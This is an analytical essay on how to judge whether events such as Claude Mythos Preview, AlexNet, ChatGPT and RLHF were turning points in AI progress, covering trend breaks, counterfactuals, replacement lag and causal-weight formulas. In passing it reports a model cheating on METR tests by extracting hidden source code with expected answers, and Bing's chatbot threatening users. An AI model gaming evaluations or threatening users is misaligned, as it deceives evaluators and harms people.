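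There are several other possible explanations for the change. Training on human ratings of answers came too early to explain it, since OpenAI had already used this method for InstructGPT in January 2022. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers fits the timing better. Laboratories could have applied it to models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its time, without teaching them to reason at length. Cleaner training data could also have helped. Epoch AI points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power when answering and visible reasoning steps all spread within the same few months. Analyzing dates can't separate the effects of changes that arrived together. That would require experiments that add one change at a time, or records of how each laboratory trained its models.

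The tests themselves might also explain part of the break. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that researchers introduced many new benchmarks in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. These separate strong models from slightly weaker ones more sharply than older benchmarks did, so steady progress would look faster once models reached them. METR's suite similarly combines very short software tasks with a separate set of longer ones, and the time horizon starts growing faster at about the point where models move from one set to the other. If Lewis is right, the index and the time horizon share a flaw and do not confirm each other. The evidence fits his account, including the absence of a break on WeirdML, which is a single test throughout. But it also fits a real acceleration in the skills that the new benchmarks test, and Lewis himself does not consider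 the case conclusive.

### The disputed jump at Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release. Anthropic calculates a version of the capabilities index for its own models, partly from internal tests, and Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend. The company's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended on where it placed the break in the trend. Placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gave an increase from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Placing it at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave an increase from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

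Both figures come from almost the same data. If the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the slope after it depends on one new model from two months later, and one point cannot distinguish a jump from a steeper slope. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only after two surprising results in a row, which is a sensible rule here.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal scatter. Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points above the line, a lead of about five months at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gain to human research, not help from AI, but kept the details secret. Another possibility is that Mythos Preview was a larger model than its predecessors, which would also suggest a one-time jump.

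METR's time horizon measurements could not settle whether the trend had changed. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 and warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

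The evidence from later in 2026 is clearer, at least for public models, which show no lasting change of slope through September 1. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, when the fitted line for reasoning models was at 160.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the line was at 162.0. No public model in the data had scored above 162.5 by September 1. If the pace had doubled on the day of the Mythos announcement, the line would have reached about 171 by then.

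Unreleased models may show a change in pace that the public models don't establish. In November 2026 METR published a partly redacted investigation of Anthropic, which had given it unusually deep access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change of pace afterwards, but he argues that Anthropic's newer internal models rule this out. Several newer models are better evidence than Mythos Preview alone, but outsiders cannot check the redacted parts of the investigation.

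The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Mythos Preview left no visible break by September in the trend for the best model that anyone can use, but it was a clear jump in the trend for the best model in existence and may have been the start of a steeper slope there.

### How trend evidence misleads

A rate of progress is meaningful only if equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress, and no AI scale guarantees that. Lewis gives the example of METR's time horizon, which rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, after nearly 13 since GPT-2 in 2019. A straight line on one scale is a curve on the other, so claims of gradual acceleration depend heavily on the choice of scale. Sharp breaks depend less on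 it, because a smooth change of scale cannot put a corner in a straight line or change the ratio between the slopes on either side of an existing corner. Joining easier tests to harder ones is not a smooth change of scale, so Lewis's objection to the 2024 break is serious.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 98% of the 82 tasks in METR's suite that take people less than four minutes, so those tasks are almost useless for measuring newer models. Replacing such tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though no model had changed. Scoring rules can matter just as much. In June 2026 METR reported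 that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

Release schedules can create apparent breaks in a trend or hide real ones. Long gaps between releases make steady progress look like leaps. If a laboratory switches from two releases a year to twelve, a method that weights every release equally will give each later year six times the weight of an earlier one. Epoch AI guarded against this by repeating its analysis with only the main numbered models of three large companies, and again with daily values interpolated along a straight line between successive records, and its conclusions held each time.

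The most common weakness is a shortage of data. Only record-setting models help locate a change in the frontier trend, and Epoch AI's two trend lines are based on 13 reasoning models and 10 others. With so few models, normal scatter can hide a large change for months. In mid-2026, the 90% range for the next record-setting model extended about 5 points above the trend line. If the pace had doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the new trend line would have taken more than four months to rise above that range. Smaller differences deserve even less attention. In a January 2026 note, METR advised against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

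Finally, a break in a test score need not carry over to the outcome the analyst named. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from Epoch AI's work to six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks its models could complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. If the named outcome is the amount of paid work AI does, the analyst needs a series that measures such work, even if it is shorter and noisier than the benchmarks.

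## Work out what would have happened without the event

Several events usually happen around the date when a trend breaks. To decide whether one of them mattered, the analyst has to describe what would have happened without it and compare that with what did happen. Nobody can observe the alternative, so political scientists have developed rules for describing it.

### Rules for a usable counterfactual

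Capoccia and Kelemen take several of their rules from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin, who edited a book on counterfactuals in 1996. The best known is the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as little of history as possible. For example, an analyst could ask what would have happened if OpenAI had postponed ChatGPT until the spring of 2023, which changes only one decision. Asking what would have happened if OpenAI had never existed would also mean removing GPT-3, the company's deal with Microsoft and the companies that its former employees founded, which are too many changes to keep track of at once.

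The change must also be consistent with everything the analyst keeps the same. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back because it considered chatbots too dangerous, it would probably have held back GPT-4 as well. To keep GPT-4 on schedule in the scenario, the analyst needs another reason for ChatGPT's delay, such as a shortage of staff.

The alternative should be one that people could really have chosen, and ideally one that they considered and narrowly rejected. Capoccia and Kelemen use as a model Henry Turner's history of January 1933, the month that ended with Hitler's appointment as German chancellor. Turner concluded that a military government was still possible by then but a return to full democracy was not, and that about a dozen people were free to decide the matter. A historian of that month can therefore usefully ask what would have happened if the army had taken power, but not what would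 have happened if democracy had recovered. Turner relied largely on newly available documents, which can contain as much evidence about rejected options as about the chosen one. For an AI company, the equivalents are emails, minutes and draft release plans.

A counterfactual should also fit what we know about how people and organisations behave. Companies usually copy a rival's successful product, so anyone who claims that nobody else would have released a popular chatbot for ten years has to explain why.

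Finally, the story should stop after a few steps. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the one before, a two-step story has a 64% chance of being right and a five-step story only 33%. An analyst might make a reasonable guess about what Google would have released in 2023 without ChatGPT, but not about what AI laws would look like in 2040.

Sometimes the alternative happened somewhere else. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for most of April 2023 after an order from the data-protection authority, so researchers could compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere. But they can't use the block to find out whether Google would have built a rival product without ChatGPT, because Google knew about ChatGPT either way. Capoccia and Kelemen similarly warn about comparing political crises, because people in the later crisis may have learned from the earlier one.

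### A necessary step that would have come anyway

An event can be necessary for an outcome and still matter little if someone would soon have taken the same step. Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate this with the European Union, whose founding treaties gradually became something close to a federal constitution. Two rulings by the European Court of Justice look like the turning points. The court ruled in 1963 that people can rely on European law directly in their national courts, and in 1964 that European law overrides conflicting national law.

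The constitution could not have developed without these doctrines. But if the court had not announced them in those years, it might well have done so later, because it had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases. National courts and governments did not all accept the doctrines until 1979, so the supposed turning point took place over sixteen years.

Capoccia and Kelemen give much more weight to Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958. It lets a national court hearing a case ask the European court how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested it, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. The procedure then became self-reinforcing, as national judges gained an ally in domestic disputes, people with grievances gained a way to challenge national policy, and the European court gained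 cases on which to build further rulings.

The argument is more convincing for the doctrines than for the article. Both rulings answered questions that national courts had sent under Article 177, and later questions sent the same way would have given the court other chances to make them, so the rulings were replaceable. But the article's obscure origin does not prove that nobody else would have proposed it. The 1951 treaty on coal and steel already contained a narrower version of the procedure, and another negotiator might have thought of extending it. Anyone who calls Article 177 pivotal has to estimate its replacement lag too.

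### How soon someone else would have done it

When rivals are close, removing an event only postpones the result. The event's effect is then the length of that delay, called the replacement lag, plus whatever the delay changes. A company's four-month lead with a tutoring agent soon stops mattering if schools can switch freely. But if the education ministry signs a five-year contract with the company in the second month, the lead determines what pupils use for five years. The analyst therefore needs to know how long the lag was and which hard-to-reverse decisions people made during it.

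A simple model can help estimate how long the result would have been delayed. If someone else has a chance *p* of producing it in each period, the chance that nobody has done so after *t* periods is (1 − *p*)^*t*, and the average wait is 1/*p* periods. With one rival who has a 10% chance each month, the average wait is ten months. With three such rivals working independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given month is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%, and the average wait falls to about 3.7 months.

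What each rival had built, planned and paid for before the event is better evidence of the lag than the date on which the next company released its version, because the event may have changed that date. A rival may hurry after seeing a success, which makes the lag look too short, or give up after being beaten, which makes it look too long.

### What simultaneous discovery shows

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on February 14, 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the same office. (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) reproduces part of a study by Brian Potter, who concludes that it was extremely common for more than one person to come up with the same invention. He suggests this happened because a new possibility, such as electricity, gives many people the same ideas, and because a serious problem, such as lamps that cause fires in mines, attracts many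 inventors who all have the same materials to work with.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) likewise described discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers turn to the problem. He thought that only discoveries made once needed a special explanation. According to Brooke, a historian of science, Merton explained them as "forestalled multiples", which others would have made if someone had not got there first.

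Merton thought that individuals mattered. *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains that he believed a genius does the work of many less talented scientists. Losing a genius would therefore delay many discoveries without preventing them.

Every lone discovery can count as a forestalled multiple, so no case could disprove the theory. Eldredge and Gould made the same complaint about treating every gap in the fossil record as missing evidence. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton calling his own hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", and favours examining individual theorems and the clever people who found them. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) summarises the views of other critics, who object that the theory neglects creativity, training and prepared minds that make use of chance.

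A list of multiples also cannot show how common multiples are, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* draws on more complete records. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model in a shared database before publication, and for 2.9% of the proteins there, more than one team made the discovery independently. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that about 2.5% of projects were overtaken by someone else's. Only about 0.02% of American patents faced a competing claim to the same invention.

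If the chance that someone picks up an abandoned idea is 2–3% each year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54–67%. But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of being picked up each year, which would leave only a 12% chance that it remained undiscovered after twenty years. He concludes that the discoveries at risk of being lost are those whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

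In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested Merton's theory on a much larger scale. They selected 12,564 articles from more than 40 million, choosing those that had many citations and had largely displaced the earlier work they built on, then looked for other articles that displaced the same work. Breakthroughs did come in groups, but Merton's model treated discoverers as arriving independently and at random, which makes large groups very rare. The real distribution had a long tail, as in the protein data, because a few ideas had many discoverers.

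Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their method can't establish this, because two articles may displace the same predecessor without being independent. For example, they credit the double-helix model of DNA both to Watson and Crick and to Franklin and Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data, so without her work, theirs might have come later.

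Research communities that could not communicate with each other provide a better test. Clancy describes how the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a problem and asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet researchers had done extensive work on such problems. A replacement discovery can therefore take decades, even in a large and able field.

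A long wait before a discovery doesn't show that someone else would have taken much longer to make it. (Roughly) Daily notes that everything needed for the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes put it together. But Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov independently developed one in the Soviet Union at about the same time, and the three shared a Nobel Prize in 1964.

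### AlexNet and the networks before it

AlexNet looks like a discovery that many people could have made. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered this neural network in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The three trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once and were made for video games.

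Other researchers had already trained similar networks on GPUs, including a group at Microsoft in 2006. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and his colleagues in Switzerland won several contests with such networks, including one for reading traffic signs, where their program made fewer mistakes than people did. AlexNet's main advance was to show that the approach also worked on 1.2 million varied photographs in 1,000 categories.

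The smallest change to history is that the Toronto team misses the 2012 contest. Its rivals would still have had the method, the photographs and affordable chips. Groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM would still have been reporting large gains from deep networks in speech recognition, partly with the help of Hinton's students. But ImageNet was an annual contest, so a rival that was ready in January 2013 might have waited until that autumn to demonstrate the method. A delay of one to two years before a rival produced a similar result seems reasonable. We can't check this estimate against the real 2013 contest, because most teams followed Toronto's example and used networks like AlexNet.

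AlexNet was therefore probably not pivotal for whether neural networks would dominate image recognition by 2020. It was more plausibly pivotal for who led the field. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013, and Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Both events might have gone differently if AlexNet had appeared a year later, but the account becomes less reliable with each further step in the chain of causes.

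### ChatGPT and the chatbots already built

By November 2022 several companies had chatbots. Google had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 and opened it to a limited group of testers in August 2022. Its sister company DeepMind had described a chatbot called Sparrow in September. Anthropic had an early version of Claude, which it was using for research instead of releasing. Meta and Character.AI had put chatbots on the public web, and OpenAI was selling developers access to models similar to the one behind ChatGPT.

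The technology was thus easy to replace, but the decision to offer a capable general chatbot to everyone for free was harder to replace. Google worried that false or offensive answers would damage its reputation. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of criticism. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and did not foresee how popular it would be. In Clancy's terms, the launch was important in retrospect but not in prospect, so rivals had less reason to try to launch one first.

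The launch quickly changed their view. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to a Reuters report cited in the discussion of AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Google announced its Bard chatbot on February 6. That date is weak evidence about the replacement lag, because ChatGPT's success had made Google hurry.

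GPT-4 is a better guide to what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed as a product, and released it on March 14, 2023. Christiano argues that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would probably have noticed when GPT-4 came out. If he is right, they would have noticed about three and a half months later without ChatGPT. But this assumes OpenAI would have given ordinary users an easy way to try GPT-4. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 without causing anything like the same excitement, so a delay of up to a year is also plausible.

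Whether the ChatGPT launch was pivotal again depends on which outcome is being considered. Without it, capable chatbots would still have existed in 2023, but the rush of users and investment would probably have come several months later. The case for calling the launch pivotal is strongest for OpenAI's own position, because if Google had released an equally popular chatbot instead, Google would have had the best-known name in AI.

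### The dispute over human feedback

Christiano's post is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique behind ChatGPT. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a way to make AI safer. Critics object that RLHF also made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

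Christiano replies that RLHF was not very important commercially at first, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. As the technique became more valuable, the chance that somebody would develop it also rose. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

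Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the discussion took place, thinks this is far too low. He considers RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and estimates that ChatGPT did as much for AI research as $10 billion of extra investment. He puts total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%.

Once they had agreed on what counted as AI investment, Christiano accepted that figure as plausible for ChatGPT. He still expected the release to have brought forward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, by only one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards that goal and a race between Google and Microsoft would add to the effect. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at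 least four to eight weeks. They therefore disagree about whether RLHF brought the date forward by days or by a month or two.

Comparing two OpenAI models gives a partial test of what RLHF added. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the training data. Both models learned from human ratings, so the comparison measures the value of the reinforcement learning step, not of human feedback as a whole.

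Habryka pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023. Commenters guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and he took its behaviour as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF did not have some of the same faults. Bing could also search the web, and Microsoft later confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. Because Bing differed in so many ways, its behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of any one difference.

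They also disagreed about whether others would have done the same work. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT at OpenAI, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated partly by safety, and that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. He wanted to see the technique emerge somewhere without such connections. Habryka had overlooked DeepMind, whose Sparrow used RLHF two months before ChatGPT. But Sparrow does not meet his test, because Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of its team, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI.

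Christiano's position also has a consistency problem. A critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that most work in science and engineering has only this kind of effect. This is a good answer, but it applies to harms as well. An analyst must use the same replacement lag for the harms of RLHF as for its benefits.

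Judging from the discussion, Christiano is probably right that RLHF would have arrived eventually, since it solved an obvious commercial problem. The timing is much less certain, because the known alternatives were not independent of his work. Without it, other laboratories would not have had the published papers they learned from.

### Process tracing

Much of this dispute rests on general expectations about how companies behave. Process tracing, which Capoccia and Kelemen recommend alongside counterfactuals, looks for evidence of each link between a particular cause and its effect. For example, if DeepSeek's R1 led Baidu to release the weights of Ernie 4.5, Baidu's leaders must have noticed R1, concluded that openness had helped DeepSeek, and changed their plans as a result, and each step could have left evidence.

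The political scientist Stephen Van Evera classified clues by how much their presence or absence proves. In a *hoop test*, the clue is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true, so its absence nearly rules the explanation out, though its presence proves little. In a *smoking-gun test*, the clue is very unlikely to exist unless the explanation is true, so finding it strongly supports the explanation. Not finding it means little, because most decisions leave no such record. The table gives invented probabilities for the Baidu case.

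| Test | Clue | Chance if R1 was the reason | Chance if it was not | Effect on the odds if present | Effect on the odds if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Baidu had not decided to open its models before R1 | 95% | 50% | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | Private minutes name R1 as the reason | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |

The effect of a clue that is present is its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing it if the explanation is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the explanation is false. Bayes' rule combines the clues:

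new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio of each clue

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3, or 25%, that R1 was the reason Baidu decided to open Ernie 4.5, because Alibaba's Qwen models and Baidu's own plans are also plausible reasons. Baidu announced the decision on February 14, 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release. The analyst judges this timing four times as likely if R1 was the reason than if it wasn't. A few days later, Baidu's chief executive told investors that DeepSeek had taught the company how much openness helps adoption. The analyst judges this statement only twice as likely if R1 was the reason, because executives often give flattering reasons for a change of course and DeepSeek was widely discussed that month. The odds become 1 × 4 × 2 to 3, or 8 to 3, which is about 73%.

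Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the analyst takes the first clue into account when judging the second. If the chief executive was only repeating the announcement's message, his remark adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 4/7, or 57%.

Even when strong evidence links an event to a decision, the decision might have happened without the event. R1 may have prompted Baidu to open its models, for example, but pressure from Qwen might have led Baidu to do so a few months later anyway. Backup causes like this make it harder to measure how much an event mattered. Suppose the analyst thinks that, if R1 was the reason, there was still a 40% chance that Baidu would have opened its models by the end of 2025 without it. The probability that the release depended on R1 is then 0.73 (the probability that R1 was the reason) × 0.6, or about 44%.

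## Put a number on an event's causal weight

The 44% chance that Baidu's release depended on R1 is one way to express an event's *causal weight*, meaning how much of an outcome, or of its probability or timing, is due to that event. Several other measures exist, and they can rank the same causes differently. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forest fire that starts when lightning hits a tree. Oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because nothing could have burned without it, whereas a careless smoker might have started a fire without the lightning. But the lightning came much closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn. The choice of formula depends on what the number is for, so the analyst has to decide that first.

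### Degrees of necessity and sufficiency

García-Montoya and Mahoney measure both conditions by imagining alternative histories. To judge necessity, the analyst removes the event, leaves everything else as it was, and asks how often the outcome then fails to happen. To judge sufficiency, the analyst keeps the event, changes the accidental circumstances around it, and asks how often the outcome still happens. One way to write the two percentages is:

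degree of necessity = share of histories without the event in which the outcome does not happen

degree of sufficiency = share of histories with the event in which the outcome happens

An important cause has to score well above 50% on necessity or sufficiency, and well above 0% on both. In the invented example of a hospital failure that led to a licensing law in 2030, the analyst might judge that without the failure, parliament would not have passed the law by the end of 2030 in 85 of 100 histories. The analyst might also judge that with the failure, but with different election results, ministers and competing news, parliament would have passed it in 55 of 100. The failure would then be 85% necessary and 55% sufficient, so it would meet both requirements.

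Nobody can count imaginary histories, so García-Montoya and Mahoney suggest looking for the closest exception. For necessity, this is the history most like ours in which the event doesn't happen but the outcome still does. If a similar fault would probably have struck another hospital a month later, the exception is close and the first failure was not very necessary. For sufficiency, it is the history most like ours in which the event happens but the outcome doesn't. If a busier week of news would have kept the bill off parliament's agenda, the failure was far from sufficient.

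Keeping everything else unchanged is essential. Suppose the law had a 30% chance of passing whether or not the minister fell ill. If the analyst imagined every possible history in which the minister stayed well, the law would fail in 70% of them. The illness would then seem 70% necessary and 30% sufficient, and would meet both requirements even though it made no difference. If the analyst instead keeps the rest of actual history, including the votes for the law, the law passes without the illness too, and the degree of necessity falls to about zero.

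The percentages also depend on the date at which the outcome is assessed. The hospital failure might be 85% necessary for a law by the end of 2030 but only 10% necessary for a law by the end of 2032, if mounting complaints would have led to one by then anyway.

### Estimating the probabilities from data

When an event is one of many similar ones, data can replace some of this guesswork. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses two definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the event, given that both happened. The 44% for Baidu is an example, and is below García-Montoya and Mahoney's 50% mark. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the event would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened.

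If the outcome follows the event with probability *p* and happens without it with probability *q*, then under two assumptions:

probability of necessity = (*p* − *q*) ÷ *p*

probability of sufficiency = (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

Suppose 1,000 companies let coding agents change their live databases, and 60 of them lose data within a year. Among 1,000 companies that do not, 15 lose data. For a company that allowed it and lost data, the chance that it would have kept the data if it had not allowed it is (0.060 − 0.015) ÷ 0.060 = 75%. For a company that did not allow it and lost nothing, the chance that allowing it would have led to a loss is 0.045 ÷ 0.985, or about 4.6%. An investigator of a past loss needs the 75%, while a manager deciding whether to give agents access needs the 4.6%.

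The formulas assume no *confounding*, which here means that the two groups of companies would have had the same rate of loss under the same rules. This would be false if careless companies were more likely to give agents access. The formulas also assume that access never prevents a loss, although an agent with access might sometimes repair a failing backup. If only this second assumption is false, the formula for necessity still gives a minimum, so the true figure in the example is between 75% and 100%.

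American courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious when there is no confounding. A doubled risk then means a probability of necessity of at least 50%, but the probability can be that high even if the risk rises by less.

Confounding can make the simple formula badly wrong. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a patient's death. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of patients who took a drug died, compared with 1.4% of those who did not. From these rates, the simple formula gives a 12.5% chance that the drug was necessary for a death. Among patients who chose for themselves whether to take it, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users died.

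Together, these figures give a very different probability of necessity, 100%. Take 2,000 patients who chose for themselves, half of them users. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so the two users who died would have survived without the drug. The trial alone could not show this, because it did not reveal that terminally ill patients tended to avoid the drug.

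Small errors in the data can overturn such a result. If 1.5% of the untreated patients in the trial had died, the expected number of deaths without the drug would rise by two, to 30. The two users who died might then have died without the drug too, so the minimum probability of necessity would fall from 100% to zero. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) restates these bounds and examines how large a sample they require.

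Companies choose whether to give agents access, much as the patients in Tian and Pearl's example chose whether to take the drug. In that example, a surviving non-user who started taking the drug could face a risk of death as high as 3.1%, although only 0.2% of users died. Similarly, a company that has refused access and lost nothing should not assume that its risk equals the 6% loss rate among companies that agreed. Tian and Pearl's method also assumes that each person's susceptibility stays the same between the observation and the decision. They consider this reasonable for patients but less so for economies. The assumption is doubtful for AI agents too, because a developer may replace the underlying model within months.

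### The criticalness score

Sometimes two historians each make a convincing case for a different turning point on the way to the same outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen designed their criticalness score to compare such claims:

criticalness = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) ÷ (1 − ln *P*₁) × ln(*T*₁ ÷ *T*ⱼ)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability just afterwards. *T*ⱼ is the length of the juncture, *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

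The score grows with the rise in probability, and more so if the juncture leaves the outcome nearly certain. Dividing by 1 − ln *P*₁ makes a rise from 65% to 95% count about 1.8 times as much as a rise from 10% to 40%. The ratio of times gives higher scores to short junctures with long-lasting consequences. Capoccia and Kelemen take its logarithm because otherwise the highest scores would go to events in the distant past, even if they had little effect.

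The score uses the lowest probability during the juncture so that it also covers crises that end without change. Suppose the chance that a company keeps its safety tests falls from 90% to 20% during a board dispute, then recovers to 95%. The chance rises by only 5 percentage points from start to end, but by 75 points from its lowest point.

The licensing law can illustrate the whole formula. In the month after the hospital failure, parliament revives the bill, and the chance of a law rises from 10% to 60%. The law passes 24 months later. One week before the final vote, a small party promises its support, and the chance rises from 90% to 95% in one day.

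Month after the failure: (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − ln 0.6) × ln 24 ≈ 1.05

Day of the promise: (0.95 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − ln 0.95) × ln 7 ≈ 0.09

Capoccia and Kelemen use the same two rises in probability to explain why a decision made years before an outcome can be more critical than one hours before it.

The score depends heavily on how the analyst dates the juncture and the outcome. In each row below, the probability rises from 10% to 60%.

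| Length of the juncture | Time until the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24 months | 2.18 |
| 1 month | 24 months | 1.05 |
| 3 months | 24 months | 0.69 |
| 1 month | 1 month | 0 |
| 1 month | Half a month | −0.23 |

A negative score is supposed to mean that the period was not a critical juncture for the outcome, but an event that raises the outcome's probability by 50 percentage points is important even if the outcome follows quickly. If the outcome comes immediately, the logarithm is minus infinity, so the formula cannot assess R1's effect on Nvidia's share price, which fell on the last day of the event. Capoccia and Kelemen acknowledge this problem. They built the score for path-dependent processes, in which the outcome is not yet certain when the juncture ends.

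Their own cases also show how much the result depends on the dates chosen. For January 1933 in Germany, they compare the one-month juncture with the twelve years that the Nazi regime lasted, which gives a ratio of 144 and a logarithm of about 5.0. But they define *T*₁ as the time until the outcome. If the outcome is a consolidated dictatorship, which Hitler had achieved by August 1934, the ratio is only 18 and its logarithm 2.9. Similarly, if the outcome of the European court's rulings is measured in 2007, the logarithm is about 3.1 when the juncture is 1963 and 1964, but about 0.6 when it is the sixteen years to 1979.

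Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula only as a heuristic, and say they are not asking historians to calculate scores. Its main use is to get people with rival accounts to state their probabilities and dates openly. An analyst who calculates scores should check whether the order of the events survives reasonable changes to the estimates. In the example of the law, suppose the first rise could have started anywhere from 5% to 20% and ended anywhere from 50% to 70%. The first event's score would then lie between about 0.56 and 1.52. The second event would still score lower, at about 0.23, if its probability had risen from 85% to 97%, so the ranking is much more secure than either score.

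### Outcomes with more causes than they needed

An outcome is *overdetermined* when it had more causes than it needed. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a standard legal example in which two people separately light fires that merge and destroy someone's property. Either fire would have been enough. Courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's act. Here it would have, whichever defendant is considered, so the test seems to show that neither fire caused the damage.

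Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, solve this by asking how much would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. Something that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. Removing one of the merged fires would make the other decisive, so *k* is 1 and each fire has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

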